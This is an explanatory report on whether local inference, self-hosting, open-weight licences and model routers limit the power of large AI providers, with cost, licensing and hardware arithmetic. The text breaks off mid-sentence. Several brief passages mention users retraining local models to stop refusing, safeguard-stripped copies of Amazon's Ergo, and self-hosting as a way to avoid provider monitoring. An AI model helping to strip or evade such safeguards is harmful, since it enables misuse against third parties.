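# Local AI inference, self-hosting and independent model routers as a check on platform concentration

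## How people reach AI models, and what dependence on a few providers means

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Most people use one by sending their text over the internet to a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which trained the model and runs it. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and users can run these on a laptop (local inference) or on servers they own or rent and administer themselves (self-hosting). Routers are services or programs that forward a request to one of several models, or to one of several companies running the same model. These alternatives might keep the large companies in check, but they might also put some uses of AI beyond anyone's supervision. How far they do either depends on who handles a request between the user and the model.

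### From the application to the chip

When a programmer asks Cline, an application that writes and edits code, to fix a bug, Cline sends the instruction and the relevant code to a model. It often does this through OpenRouter, a router and marketplace that offers hundreds of models through one standard interface. Where several companies run the same model, OpenRouter can choose among them by price, delay or throughput, and a customer can name a second model as a fallback. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) ranked Cline first among the applications whose OpenRouter traffic was public, with about 315 billion tokens in the week before 11 April 2025. A token is the unit in which the industry counts and prices text, roughly a short word or part of one.

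The company that receives the forwarded request is the host. Its servers store the model's weights, which are the numbers, usually billions of them, that the model learned in training. To run inference, the servers split the request into tokens and use those tokens and the weights to compute a probability for every possible next token. They select one, add it to the text, and repeat the calculation until the answer is complete. Each token takes computing time, so hosts charge per million tokens read and per million tokens written. The hosts that Fradkin mentions include DeepInfra, Groq and Lambda, which serve smaller open models, and Microsoft's Azure, which serves OpenAI's GPT-4o, as OpenAI itself also does.

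The developer, which trained the model, may never see the request. If the developer has published the weights, the model is open-weight, even if the training data and code are not public, and any company with enough hardware can host it. A closed model runs only on servers that its developer controls or authorises. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) adds a middle category, gated models, to which the public has limited access. OpenAI and Anthropic develop and host their own models, and "provider" here means a company that does both.

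It is useful to distinguish a model's host from its developer, even when different hosts offer the model under the same name. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied request logs, prices and continuous speed measurements for hosted open-weight models from the last quarter of 2025. They concluded that a customer buys one host's service at one time, with its own price, speed, reliability and limit on text length.

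The host usually relies on a cloud company that owns the data centre. According to Corrigan, the vast majority of commercial AI developers depend on Amazon, Google or Microsoft for computing. Nvidia and AMD design the chips in the data centre, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML builds machines that TSMC cannot do without. The programmer's bug has therefore involved an application, a router, a host, a developer, a cloud company and several chip companies, of which the programmer chose perhaps one or two.

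In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to map the relationships among about 9,700 organisations. They call one organisation "upstream" of another when it supplies something the other needs for its work with AI. They aimed to show who relies on whom for scarce inputs, because a company that controls such an input can set terms for everyone downstream of it. The relationships form a network more than a chain, since the same company can have several roles and some relationships are circular, as when companies invest in one another. The map leaves out private deals.

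Companies differ a good deal in how many of these layers they occupy. Corrigan contrasts Google, which has its own data centres, models, applications and app store, with Anthropic, which trains models and builds applications but rents much of its computing and reaches many customers through other firms. If the programmer had asked Gemini about the bug in one of Google's own applications, a single company would have handled the request from the application down to the cloud. Anthropic can have more power than its users but less than its suppliers.

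### Concentration and dependence

Two complaints about this arrangement are easily confused: that a few firms hold most of the market, and that users cannot leave their supplier. The first is about the market's concentration, which rises as fewer firms hold more of the sales. The second is about a user's dependence, meaning how much that user would lose if a particular supplier changed its behaviour or disappeared.

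Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of all firms in the market:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If four firms hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a market, the squares of their shares are 1,600, 900, 400 and 100, which add up to an index of 3,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the leader here has four times the smallest firm's share but contributes sixteen times as much to the total. The index ranges from close to zero for a market of very many small firms to 10,000 for a monopoly. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* classifies markets between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated and those above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same value, so 3,000 corresponds to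 about 3.3 equal firms.

The index depends heavily on what one counts. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found an index near 500 for the organisations that release leading models, and one above 5,000 when the same organisations were grouped by country. Akimitsu also repeats an old warning from competition economics that a high index does not prove market power, since an efficient firm can win a large share fairly.

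A user's dependence on one provider can be low in a concentrated market and high in an unconcentrated one. A market of three equal firms has an index of about 3,333, far into the highly concentrated range. Suppose a user has accounts with all three, has written software that works with each of them, and tests them against one another every month. If one firm doubles its price, this user can switch the same afternoon by changing a setting. A market of fifty firms with 2 percent each has an index of only 200. Suppose a clinic has paid one of the fifty to train its closed model further on the clinic's records, and has built its software around that firm's interface. The adapted model exists only on that firm's servers. If the firm doubles its price, the clinic could not easily switch to any of the other forty-nine within the year.

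The index therefore ranks the two markets the wrong way round for these two users. Concentration still matters to someone who can switch providers easily, because switching protects that user from a change by one firm but not from the same change by all three. In May 2026 the programmer Simon Willison noted in *Gemini 3.5 Flash* that Google had priced that model at three times its predecessor, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost twice as much as GPT-5.4, and that Claude Opus 4.7 cost about 1.46 times as much as the version before it. These were new models, so the prices are not directly comparable, and nothing suggests that the firms coordinated. Still, a customer who wanted the newest model from any of the three had to pay more.

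The clinic and the mobile user differ in their switching cost, which is what a user loses in money, time or quality by moving to another model or host. A high switching cost lets a provider charge more than its rival. Let C be the one-off cost of moving, T the number of months over which the user expects to benefit, and q the monthly value of any quality lost in the move. The provider can then charge roughly C/T + q more per month than its rival before the user would be better off moving. If rewriting and retesting the software costs $6,000, the user looks twelve months ahead, and the rival's model is equally good, the provider can charge up to $500 a month more.

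Multi-homing, the use of several competing providers at once, lowers C because the user has already done most of the work of moving, though they have to keep several connections tested. Fradkin found it to be common in the two coding and two chat applications he examined. In Cline, Claude 3.7 Sonnet accounted for the most tokens and Gemini 2.5 Pro came second, with several other models also in use. But the figures are totals for each application, so they don't show whether individual users switch between models or each stick to one.

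The same data contain a puzzle about q. On a router C is small, since switching often means only changing the model's name in a settings file. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed popular at $3 per million tokens when Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored higher on a coding benchmark, 72.9 percent to 60.4 percent (with Claude's extended reasoning switched off). Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had qualities that benchmarks miss, or that people stayed because of its brand or its fit with particular coding tools. If so, a good part of the switching cost is what users believe they would lose, which a common interface does not remove.

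### What a provider can do to a dependent user

The provider of a closed model can raise the price, change the terms, retire the model, restrict who may use it, and read what users send. Most of these powers have legitimate uses, and the companies in the cases below mostly gave reasons for their actions, but users who depend on a provider bear the consequences regardless.

When a provider retires a model, its users may have to pay more for the replacement. On 17 June 2025, Google announced in *Gemini 2.5* (Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick, 2025) that Gemini 2.5 Flash was now a stable product. The model was identical to the preview of 20 May, but SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the price of a million input tokens rose from 15 cents to 30. Customers using an earlier preview, from April, could keep the old price until 15 July, when Google planned to retire that version. IT Brief UK (2025) reported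 that they would then have to move to the stable version or to the preview of a smaller model. Because the weights were closed, no other host could keep serving the April version. The computer scientist Colin Raffel (2025) complains in *Small, personalized language models as a meaningful step* that providers frequently retire versions that users have come to rely on.

Scheduled price increases have since become common. In November 2026, Willison (2026) reproduced Google's price list for Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, which showed that the prices of both models would double on 1 December, from $2 to $4 per million input tokens and from $10 to $20 per million output tokens. Providers do not carry out every increase they announce. In August 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reported that Anthropic had cancelled a scheduled increase for Claude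 Sonnet 5.

The best-documented case of a provider changing its terms is Anthropic's treatment of third-party agent software in 2026. OpenClaw is an open-source tool for running AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, sometimes around the clock. Many people ran it on a flat-rate Claude subscription, which started at $20 a month. Late on 3 April, Anthropic announced that subscriptions would stop covering such tools the next day. TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* quoted an email in which the company told customers to use pay-as-you-go billing or other separately priced access. The Next Web (2026) reported that some users, presumably the heaviest, faced increases of up to 50 times their previous monthly cost.

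Anthropic justified the change by citing capacity. An agent that runs all day uses far more computing than a person typing, and heavy use can slow the service for everyone else. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny as saying, "Our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools." The company softened the change with a one-time credit. Anthropic's *Extra usage credit for Pro, Max, and Team plans* (2026) set the credit at $20 for the cheapest eligible plan and up to $200 for others, with a deadline of 17 April to claim it.

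Anthropic announced a further billing overhaul for 15 June, under which third-party applications and its own toolkit for building agents would draw on a separate monthly credit. It shelved the plan just before it was due to take effect, as a price war with OpenAI loomed, The Decoder reported in *Anthropic backs off unpopular billing overhaul as price war with OpenAI looms* (2026). In the 15 June update to *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026), Anthropic wrote that third-party applications "still" draw on subscription limits, which is hard to reconcile with the April email unless the company had relented in between. In *Your AI Stack Is Rented*, the engineer Pini Shvartsman accepted that the April decision may have been rational but called it "platform risk made visible". That seems right, because even if Anthropic's reasons were sound, a user who had built a workflow on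 the flat rate had less than two days' notice.

Restricting access is harder to judge when the stated reason is public safety. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release. The model's system card, the document reporting its tests, attributed the decision to a large increase in capabilities. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Under Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 further organisations received access to secure their own systems, at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Three outside clouds also hosted the model, but only on Anthropic's conditions. Google Cloud, for example, offered it to "a select group" of customers. Everyone else went without, because no other host had the model. Willison, who was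 among those without access, wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* that he thought the security risks were credible and the delay was a reasonable trade-off. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

A provider could use the same power for worse reasons. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, raised the possibility that an established company might cut off a start-up that threatened to compete with it. NTIA's *Competition, Innovation, and Research* presents open weights as a partial protection, because they let the start-up build on a model that a rival cannot switch off, and may lower its switching costs.

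A provider can read users' requests without changing any policy, because a host ordinarily needs a request in readable form to compute an answer. Whoever runs the model can therefore see the source code, contract or patient's notes that a user sends. NTIA counted control over sensitive data among the advantages of running one's own model, particularly in health care and education. But a provider that can read requests can also notice that someone is using its model to prepare an attack, and refuse. Raffel, who would like people to move to local models, says malicious use is his greater concern about them. Local models come without the provider's filters, and users can retrain them to stop refusing requests.

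This report examines whether being able to run a model elsewhere, or route requests to another host, limits large providers' power over their users. The same ability has safety drawbacks, because it lets people avoid the monitoring and refusals that a provider can impose.

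## What downloadable weights free a user from, and what they do not

A user with a copy of a model's weights can keep running the model after its developer retires it or raises its price. But few people own the hardware to run the largest models, and many licences restrict who may offer a model to others. People use the word "open" in all of these cases, so it helps to ask exactly what the user may do.

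### Four tests of openness

How much freedom downloadable weights give a user depends partly on whether the user may download and keep a copy, run it for any purpose, including a commercial one, and change it, usually by fine-tuning (training the model further on new data). It also depends on whether the user may move the model to another host if the current one becomes expensive or unreliable.

Each permission protects against a different problem. A user who holds the weights can keep using a version after the developer retires it. Running them on one's own machines prevents outside companies from reading the requests. A clinic that is allowed to change the weights can adapt a model to its records and keep the result, whatever its old supplier does. Being able to move a model to another host matters most to people who will never run a large model themselves, because switching hosts is their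 only way to respond to a price increase.

The four tests do not cover how the developer made the model. In the lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) reserved the term "open source" for releases that include the training data and code as well as the weights, so that others can replicate and study the model. One of Lambert's examples is OLMo, from the research institute Ai2. Outsiders can inspect OLMo's training data and, with enough computing power, retrain the model with changes. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall between weights-only and open-source releases, because Nvidia publishes much of their data but not all.

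Full openness is rare among the best-known models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, asks for. Usage of the term "fully open" also varies. RedMonk (2026) applies it to any model under a licence that the Initiative has approved, such as Apache or MIT, while other writers reserve it for models whose developers have also published the data. Missing data is only a minor obstacle for someone who wants to leave a provider, because a host needs only the weights, but it matters more when somebody has to train a successor.

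### Licences, services and size

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer founded in 2023, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July 2026. The Moonshot AI licence begins generously, with permission "to deal in the Software without restriction", which includes modifying the model and selling copies. Two conditions then apply to larger companies:

- A company that sells access to the model as a service "must enter into a separate agreement with Moonshot AI" if it and its affiliates took in more than $20 million over any twelve consecutive months.
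- A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3" prominently.

Neither condition applies to purely internal use. The licence also excludes the "mere relaying of requests to models hosted by others" from its definition of a model service, so a router that only forwards requests does not need an agreement.

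A bank with its own servers can therefore hold, run and change K3 for its own work without asking anyone. Moving K3 to an outside host is more restricted. The newsletter Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds it, so a customer can use only hosts that are very small or have a deal with Moonshot, which can choose whom to deal with. Interconnected also points out that a contract with a Chinese company gives the US government something to forbid, while a download alone may not. The terms have tightened quickly. Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the licence for Kimi K2 a year earlier had only the condition about displaying the name.

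Even that condition was hard to interpret. In *A new kind of badgeware license?*, posted to an Open Source Initiative mailing list, Duan (2025) asked whether it would cover someone who used Kimi only to clean a dataset and then trained another model on the result. The K3 licence's conditions still depend on whether a product "used" the model, so a cautious company might want a lawyer's opinion before relying on the free terms.

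Amazon took a similar approach with Ergo, a model for coding and agents that it released on 1 December 2026. Users pay no licence fee to run, modify or redistribute it, but The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reported that hosts with revenue above the same $20 million threshold need Amazon's agreement. According to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), the licence also forbids users to deliberately bypass the model's safeguards, yet copies altered to bypass them were circulating a day after the release. The Chinese developer MiniMax requires written authorisation even to run its M2.7 model commercially, BestHub reported, though personal research and experiments are free.

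An open-weight model can also be closed in practice if its developer is the only host. Moonshot was the only host of Kimi K3.1 Pro for the model's first twelve days. When Willison tried it on 23 October (*Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026), it was available only through Moonshot's own service, and Moonshot had promised to release the weights by 4 November. Moonshot kept the promise, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the weights were on Hugging Face, the website from which most people download models. K3 had also been available only from Moonshot for a period in July. Demand surged within 48 hours of its debut, and The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* reported that Moonshot suspended new subscriptions to protect the service for existing customers. People without a subscription had no other way to use K3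 that week.

After a developer releases a model's weights, customers who stay with its service are still subject to its prices, and it can still read their requests, but they can now run the same model elsewhere. Moving to another host may bring new restrictions. Databricks, a data company that hosts Kimi models, forbids its customers to use them or their output to build competing AI systems. The K3 licence has no such rule, so a user's rights over the same weights can depend on whether they download the model or rent it.

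The last difficulty is the models' size. K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes. Ergo's smallest official version is 626 gigabytes and, according to KIberblick, needs at least four of Nvidia's GB300 chips or eight B200s, which are data-centre chips. Although anyone may run these models, few have the hardware to do so, and for everyone else the practical value of the release depends on how many hosts offer it. Two days after Ergo came out, ModelIndex.ai's *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed nine. The cheapest charged $0.90 per million input tokens, compared with Amazon's $1.00, and one host accepted only about a quarter as much text at a time as Amazon did. For K3, Willison counted seven hosts on OpenRouter on the day of release, and most of them charged the same as Moonshot. So far the other hosts have offered customers continuity more than savings. Interconnected expects hosts to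 pay Moonshot a share of their revenue, which would leave them little room to undercut it.

Other hosts can also offer terms that the developer does not. In its European regions, Amazon offers Ergo only through global routing, which may send a request to data centres anywhere in the world. A company that must keep its data in the EU cannot use Ergo on Amazon's cloud, but it could rent a suitable server in Frankfurt and run the downloaded weights there.

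### Why a release is permanent

Weights are files that a program can run without contacting the developer. If Moonshot deleted K3 from Hugging Face, every existing copy would still work, and their owners could share them. Users of Gemini 2.5 Flash had no copies of the model when Google scheduled an early version for retirement in 2025.

A user's legal right to keep using downloaded weights is a little less certain than their technical ability to do so. The K3 licence has no clause that lets Moonshot AI end it, but it also does not state that the permission is irrevocable. If Moonshot tried to withdraw the permission, a court might have to decide whether it could. A company that breaks the licence's conditions could presumably lose the permission. Still, a developer that wants stricter terms normally applies them to its next model, as Moonshot did with K3, and users of earlier models keep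 the terms they had.

Mistakes in published weights are also permanent. A provider that finds criminals using its closed model can change the model or block the account the same day, but a developer that has published weights can only release a better version and hope people switch to it, so it has to take any precautions before release. Moonshot said it had weakened K3.1 Pro's hacking skills, and Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company cut hacking data before publishing the weights.

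A user who has downloaded a model can keep using it without the developer, but still depends on someone else to produce a newer one. In three years, a stored copy of K3 will have the same flaws and contain no information about events after its training. Its owner can fine-tune it on newer material, which helps with facts and narrow tasks. Training a successor from scratch takes far more computing, along with data that Moonshot has not published. Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, is cheaper, but the programmer Martin Alderson points out in *Open weights are quietly closing up* that it still requires a good base model.

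### How far open models trail

How much this matters depends on how quickly a stored model falls behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which combines many tests into one score. For an open model with score x, he looked for the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least x. If that day is s(x), the lag on day t is

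L(t) = t − s(x)

The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the closed models on 3 December, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Kimi scores 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September, 64 days before Kimi's weights came out on 4 November and 93 days before 3 December. Ergo scores 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached on 9 June, 177 days before 3 December. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

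Since s(x) never changes for a given model, its lag grows by one day every day. The lag of open models as a group falls only when someone publishes a better one. A figure taken on release day therefore shows the lag at its smallest, and an average over many months is a fairer guide to what a user will experience. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, put the average since January 2026 at four months and compared the gap in ability to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

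Raschka's method counts only closed models that the public could use, and he notes that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The result also depends on which tests go into the index. Raschka avoided Artificial Analysis's better-known Intelligence Index because its tests change between versions. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on that index in October, according to Willison, and 47 in early December, according to KIberblick.

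Other analysts have reached conflicting conclusions about the trend. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, used the Intelligence Index and found that the gap peaked at nearly 10 months around December 2024, with DeepSeek V3, and later narrowed to 2 to 3.5 months. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 separate benchmarks and found that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. The same analysis offers a possible reason for the disagreement, finding that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on benchmarks with public questions but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

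Developers can train on public benchmark questions, or on material that closely resembles them, and so raise a model's score without improving it as much on other tasks. Amazon (2026) tested models on public benchmarks and on tasks from its own businesses that it had kept out of training, and the results fit this explanation. Higher scores are better in every row of the table.

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Ergo (open) | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) |
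|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE: coding, public | 77.9 | 74.2 | 71.3 | 75.2 |
| AI SWE: coding, Amazon's private tasks | 58.6 | 65.4 | 85.3 | 78.7 |
| Ultra Long Horizon: Amazon's private tasks | 13.1 | 20.5 | 60.1 | 72.6 |
| GDPval-AA: professional work, public | 89.0 | 86.2 | 90.8 | 84.4 |

Kimi beat both Claude models on the public coding test but fell 27 points behind Opus 5.5 on Amazon's private coding tasks. Amazon wrote those tasks and has an interest in the result, so Ergo's lead over Kimi on them is somewhat suspect. Ergo's gap with the closed models is more believable, because Amazon gains nothing by publishing it. On professional tasks, shown in the last row, all four models score within a few points of each other. For an office that mainly wants reports drafted, the lag may already be close to zero, but for someone who wants an agent to work alone on a long task, it is much larger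 than three months.

A benchmark score also leaves out the service around a model, such as the contractual commitments on reliability and confidentiality that Alderson says large providers offer. These providers may also have an advantage in training. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, suggests that closed laboratories could improve their models directly from user feedback. A developer whose model runs on other people's machines misses most of that feedback.

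### Why firms give weights away

Training a model of this size is expensive, so the supply depends on companies that have some other reason to publish one.

The simplest reason to release a model's weights is to sell something that goes with the model. A company using AI has to pay for both a model and the computing to run it. If the model is free, the company can afford more computing, and it no longer has to buy from a provider that chooses the chips and the cloud. Nvidia, which sells the chips, reportedly plans to spend $26 billion on building open-weight models. Its models are not yet among the leaders. In Amazon's tests, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 4.1 on the private coding tasks, compared with 58.6 for Kimi, although Nvidia has since announced a newer generation.

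Users can run the downloaded weights of Amazon's Ergo model outside Amazon's cloud, but the model may work best inside it. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reported that Ergo's fastest version, which writes 2,200 tokens a second, runs on a new Amazon chip. *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes TechCrunch as saying it was unclear how easily others would be able to run Ergo at first, since Amazon had optimised it for its own hardware. Amazon says that customers asked for open weights because they want control over their AI. That may well be true, but Amazon, which sells both cloud services and its own chips, would also benefit if those customers then paid it to host the model.

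Moonshot's problem, by contrast, was that hardly anyone knew it. Interconnected recounts that the first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company decided to publish the weights of later ones. Programmers abroad began to use them, and K3 reached the front page of the *New York Times*. Publishing the weights also let other hosts serve K3 to customers Moonshot lacked the computing capacity for, and to those who would never have sent their data to a Chinese company.

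Giving weights away can also weaken a rival. A developer that earns its money elsewhere loses little by releasing for free what its competitors sell, and those competitors may have to cut their prices. This motive tends to fade once the developer has a model good enough to charge for. That would explain some of Meta's behaviour. Its Llama models were for a time the best-known open weights, but in mid-2026 Alderson reported that Meta had released none of its newer Muse Spark models. Alibaba, which owns China's largest cloud, offered the most advanced version of its Qwen model only on that cloud.

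Governments also have reasons to support open models. Mozilla describes a public consortium in Switzerland that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code. Alderson suspects that the Chinese state subsidises its developers, perhaps heavily, but gives no figures. Chinese companies now dominate the field. Lambert's timeline of important open-weight models has no Chinese entries in 2023, but nine of its ten entries from January 2025 to August 2026 are Chinese. The exception is OpenAI's gpt-oss. A user who leaves an American provider for the best open model is therefore likely to depend on a Chinese developer for the next version, and on the American and Chinese governments continuing to allow it. Amazon is selling Ergo partly to companies that are uncomfortable with this dependence.

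Alderson feared that developers might stop releasing most of the best open models within a year. So far that has not happened, and more companies publish strong models now than a year ago. By December, Amazon could compare Ergo with recent open models from the American companies Thinking Machines and Reflection AI, and with a "Muse Spark Open", which suggests that Meta has at least partly changed its mind. Alderson also observed that licences were getting stricter. That has held up better, since more publishers of strong models now want a share of what hosts earn, although DeepSeek has loosened its terms.

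Plans can also change abruptly. Amazon closed its laboratory for artificial general intelligence in July 2026, and outsiders assumed it had given up on large models until Ergo appeared a little over four months later. Discussing that release in *Podcast #21*, Lambert (2026) said a crucial question was whether revenue-sharing licences make money, because that may decide whether such models last. If the licences don't make money, companies like Moonshot, which have little to sell except access to their models, have the strongest reason to stop publishing weights. Nvidia and Amazon could keep publishing weights as long as free models help them sell chips and computing.

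## Running a model on one's own hardware

Downloaded weights are useful only to someone with access to a machine that can run them. The machine may belong to the user, to a cloud company that rents it out, or to a host that runs the model and sells the output. Each arrangement frees the user from different companies, and those that give the user more independence tend to cost more.

### Four ways to run an open model

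The easiest way to stop depending on a model developer's own service is to buy tokens from a third-party host. But that host has much the same powers as the developer, and the customer's main protection is being able to switch to another host.

A company can instead rent servers and install the model itself. It then decides which version to run and what records to keep, and no host handles its requests. The cloud company still owns the machines, so it can raise the rent, turn the customer away or, in principle, inspect a running server's memory. The customer can leave by copying the weights to another cloud, which is quick if that cloud has suitable chips available.

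An organization that runs a model on its own servers does not depend on a cloud company either. A hospital with its own server room can keep patients' notes in the building, and no outside company can switch the model off. But the hospital has to buy the chips, pay for electricity and employ people who can repair the system. A doctor who uses the model still depends on the hospital's administrators, who can read the doctor's requests.

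Local inference, on the user's own laptop or desktop, removes these administrators too. The text never leaves the device, and the model works without an internet connection.

| Way of running the model | Whom the user stops depending on | Who or what can still fail the user |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens from a third-party host | The developer's own service | The host |
| Self-hosting on rented servers | Any host | The cloud company |
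| Self-hosting on owned servers | The cloud company | The organisation's own staff and budget |
| Local inference | The server's administrators | The device's memory and speed |

### What fits in memory

A machine has to hold all of a model's weights in fast memory, or it will run the model very slowly. The space they need is

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

where a parameter is simply one of the weights. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters, according to OpenRouter's *OpenAI* page for it, and OpenAI published most of them at about 4 bits each. The formula gives 117 × 4 ÷ 8 = 58.5 GB. Apple's Mac Studio, a desktop computer, came with up to 128 GB of memory in its M4 Max version, and localmodel.run's *Can I run gpt-oss 120B on Apple M4 Max (128GB)?* estimates that about 96 GB of this is available to a model. The same page puts the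 4-bit model at 62.4 GB, a little above the formula, because 4-bit formats also store some scaling numbers and keep a few sensitive weights at higher precision. It fits comfortably either way.

A model with 70 billion parameters needs 35 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter and 70 GB at 8 bits, so both versions fit. At 16 bits, a common precision for published weights, it needs 140 GB, which is too much.

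The model also stores intermediate results for every token it has read or written, to avoid recomputing them. The size of this stored context varies greatly with the model's design. oMLX's *gpt-oss-120b-MXFP4-Q8*, a community benchmark run on a 128 GB M4 Max, recorded peak memory use of 59.5 GB with about 1,000 tokens of text and 60.5 GB with 32,000. By contrast, a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers might store two sets of 1,024 numbers per layer for each token, at two bytes per number. That takes 80 × 2 × 1,024 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token, or about 10.5 GB for 32,000 tokens.

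Large models fit on a desktop only because of quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits. A 16-bit weight can take about 65,000 values, while a 4-bit weight can take only 16. The software therefore divides the weights into small groups, stores a shared scale for each group, and rounds each weight to the nearest of the 16 steps on that scale.

The rounding makes answers slightly worse. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, tested eight open models at 16, 8 and 4 bits on three sets of 10,000 questions. Each halving of the bits lowered accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points, while going from 16 to 4 bits cut energy use by a factor of 3 to 3.5. On a set of graduate-level questions, the Chinese model Qwen3-14B scored 54.5 percent at 16 bits, 52.0 at 8 and 49.0 at 4. The smaller Qwen3-4B scored 48.5 percent at 16 bits. By the formula, Qwen3-14B takes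 7 GB at 4 bits and Qwen3-4B takes 8 GB at 16 bits. Someone short of memory therefore does at least as well with the larger model at 4 bits as with the smaller one at 16. Developers can reduce the loss of accuracy by simulating the rounding during training, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.

### How fast it can write

To write one token, the chip has to read from memory every weight that it uses for that token. When a machine serves one person, this reading usually takes longer than the calculations. The memory bandwidth, or the number of bytes the chip can read per second, therefore sets a ceiling:

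tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ (active parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8)

The active parameters are those the model uses for each token, which in a dense model is all of them. For a dense 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter, the chip must read 35 GB per token. The M4 Max can read 546 GB per second, so it can generate at most 546 ÷ 35 = 15.6 tokens per second.

The model gpt-oss-120b has more parameters but a much higher ceiling, because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a trained selector that picks a few of them for each token. It therefore uses only 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters per token, which take up 2.55 GB at 4 bits each. The ceiling is 546 ÷ 2.55 = 214 tokens per second, almost fourteen times that of the dense model. All the experts still have to be in memory, since the next token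 may need different ones. This design suits desktops like the Mac Studio, which have plenty of memory but modest bandwidth. Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip, has only one and a half times as much memory as the M4 Max but nearly fifteen times the bandwidth.

Real speeds are well below the ceiling. In the oMLX benchmark, the M4 Max generated 75 tokens per second with a short text and 30 with 32,000 tokens of context, which is still faster than most people read. The time per token rose from 13 to 33 milliseconds. Reading the extra gigabyte of stored context should take about 2 milliseconds, so bandwidth accounts for little of the slowdown. The rest probably comes from the extra calculations on a long text and from software that handles them inefficiently.

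Reading a prompt is limited by calculation speed instead, because the chip can process many of the prompt's tokens together. With a 32,000-token prompt, the M4 Max read about 700 tokens per second, so the user waited about 46 seconds for the first word of the answer. This delay matters a lot to programmers, whose tools send large amounts of code with each request. Apple (2026) has since announced a Mac Studio with the M5 Max chip, which it says reads prompts up to 3.9 times as fast. But the chip's memory bandwidth rose only to 614 GB per second, which raises the maximum writing speed by 12 percent.

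### Batching and software

A data centre can process far more tokens on each chip by batching, or computing the next token for many users at once. The chip can read a weight from memory once and use it for everyone in the batch. One Nvidia H100 running gpt-oss-120b can process a total of 8,973 tokens per second while each user still receives 50 per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *Running gpt-oss-120b on H100*. Most of that total is probably text the model reads, because the test requests had eight times as much input as output.

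A desktop gains less from handling several requests at once. When oMLX's tester sent the M4 Max eight requests together, its total output only doubled, from 75 to 151.5 tokens per second. One likely reason is that different requests use different experts, so the chip must read more weights. One person also rarely sends eight requests at once, although someone running several agents might.

llama.cpp and Ollama are among the best-known programs for running models. llama.cpp runs quantized models on ordinary computers, and Ollama can download and start a model with a single command. Companies that serve many users often choose vLLM, which specialises in processing requests in batches. The localmodel.run page calls vLLM unsuitable for Macs, but Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran it on an M4 Max and found llama.cpp only slightly more power-efficient.

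Many of these programs accept requests in the format that OpenAI uses. A programmer can often move an application from OpenAI to a local model by changing an address in the settings, which reduces the one-time work of switching. A programmer can also easily leave such a server open to anyone on the internet by mistake.

### How much work a local model can take over

Saad-Falcon and colleagues, who work at Stanford University and at Together AI, a company that hosts open models, wanted to know how many everyday requests could move from data centres to local machines. They tested more than 20 models with at most 20 billion active parameters each, on eight kinds of chip. Of roughly one million queries, 500,000 were real prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT and 500,000 were reasoning questions, with 38,500 multiple-choice questions on top. Each was a single turn, meaning one question and one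 answer. The researchers' main measure was

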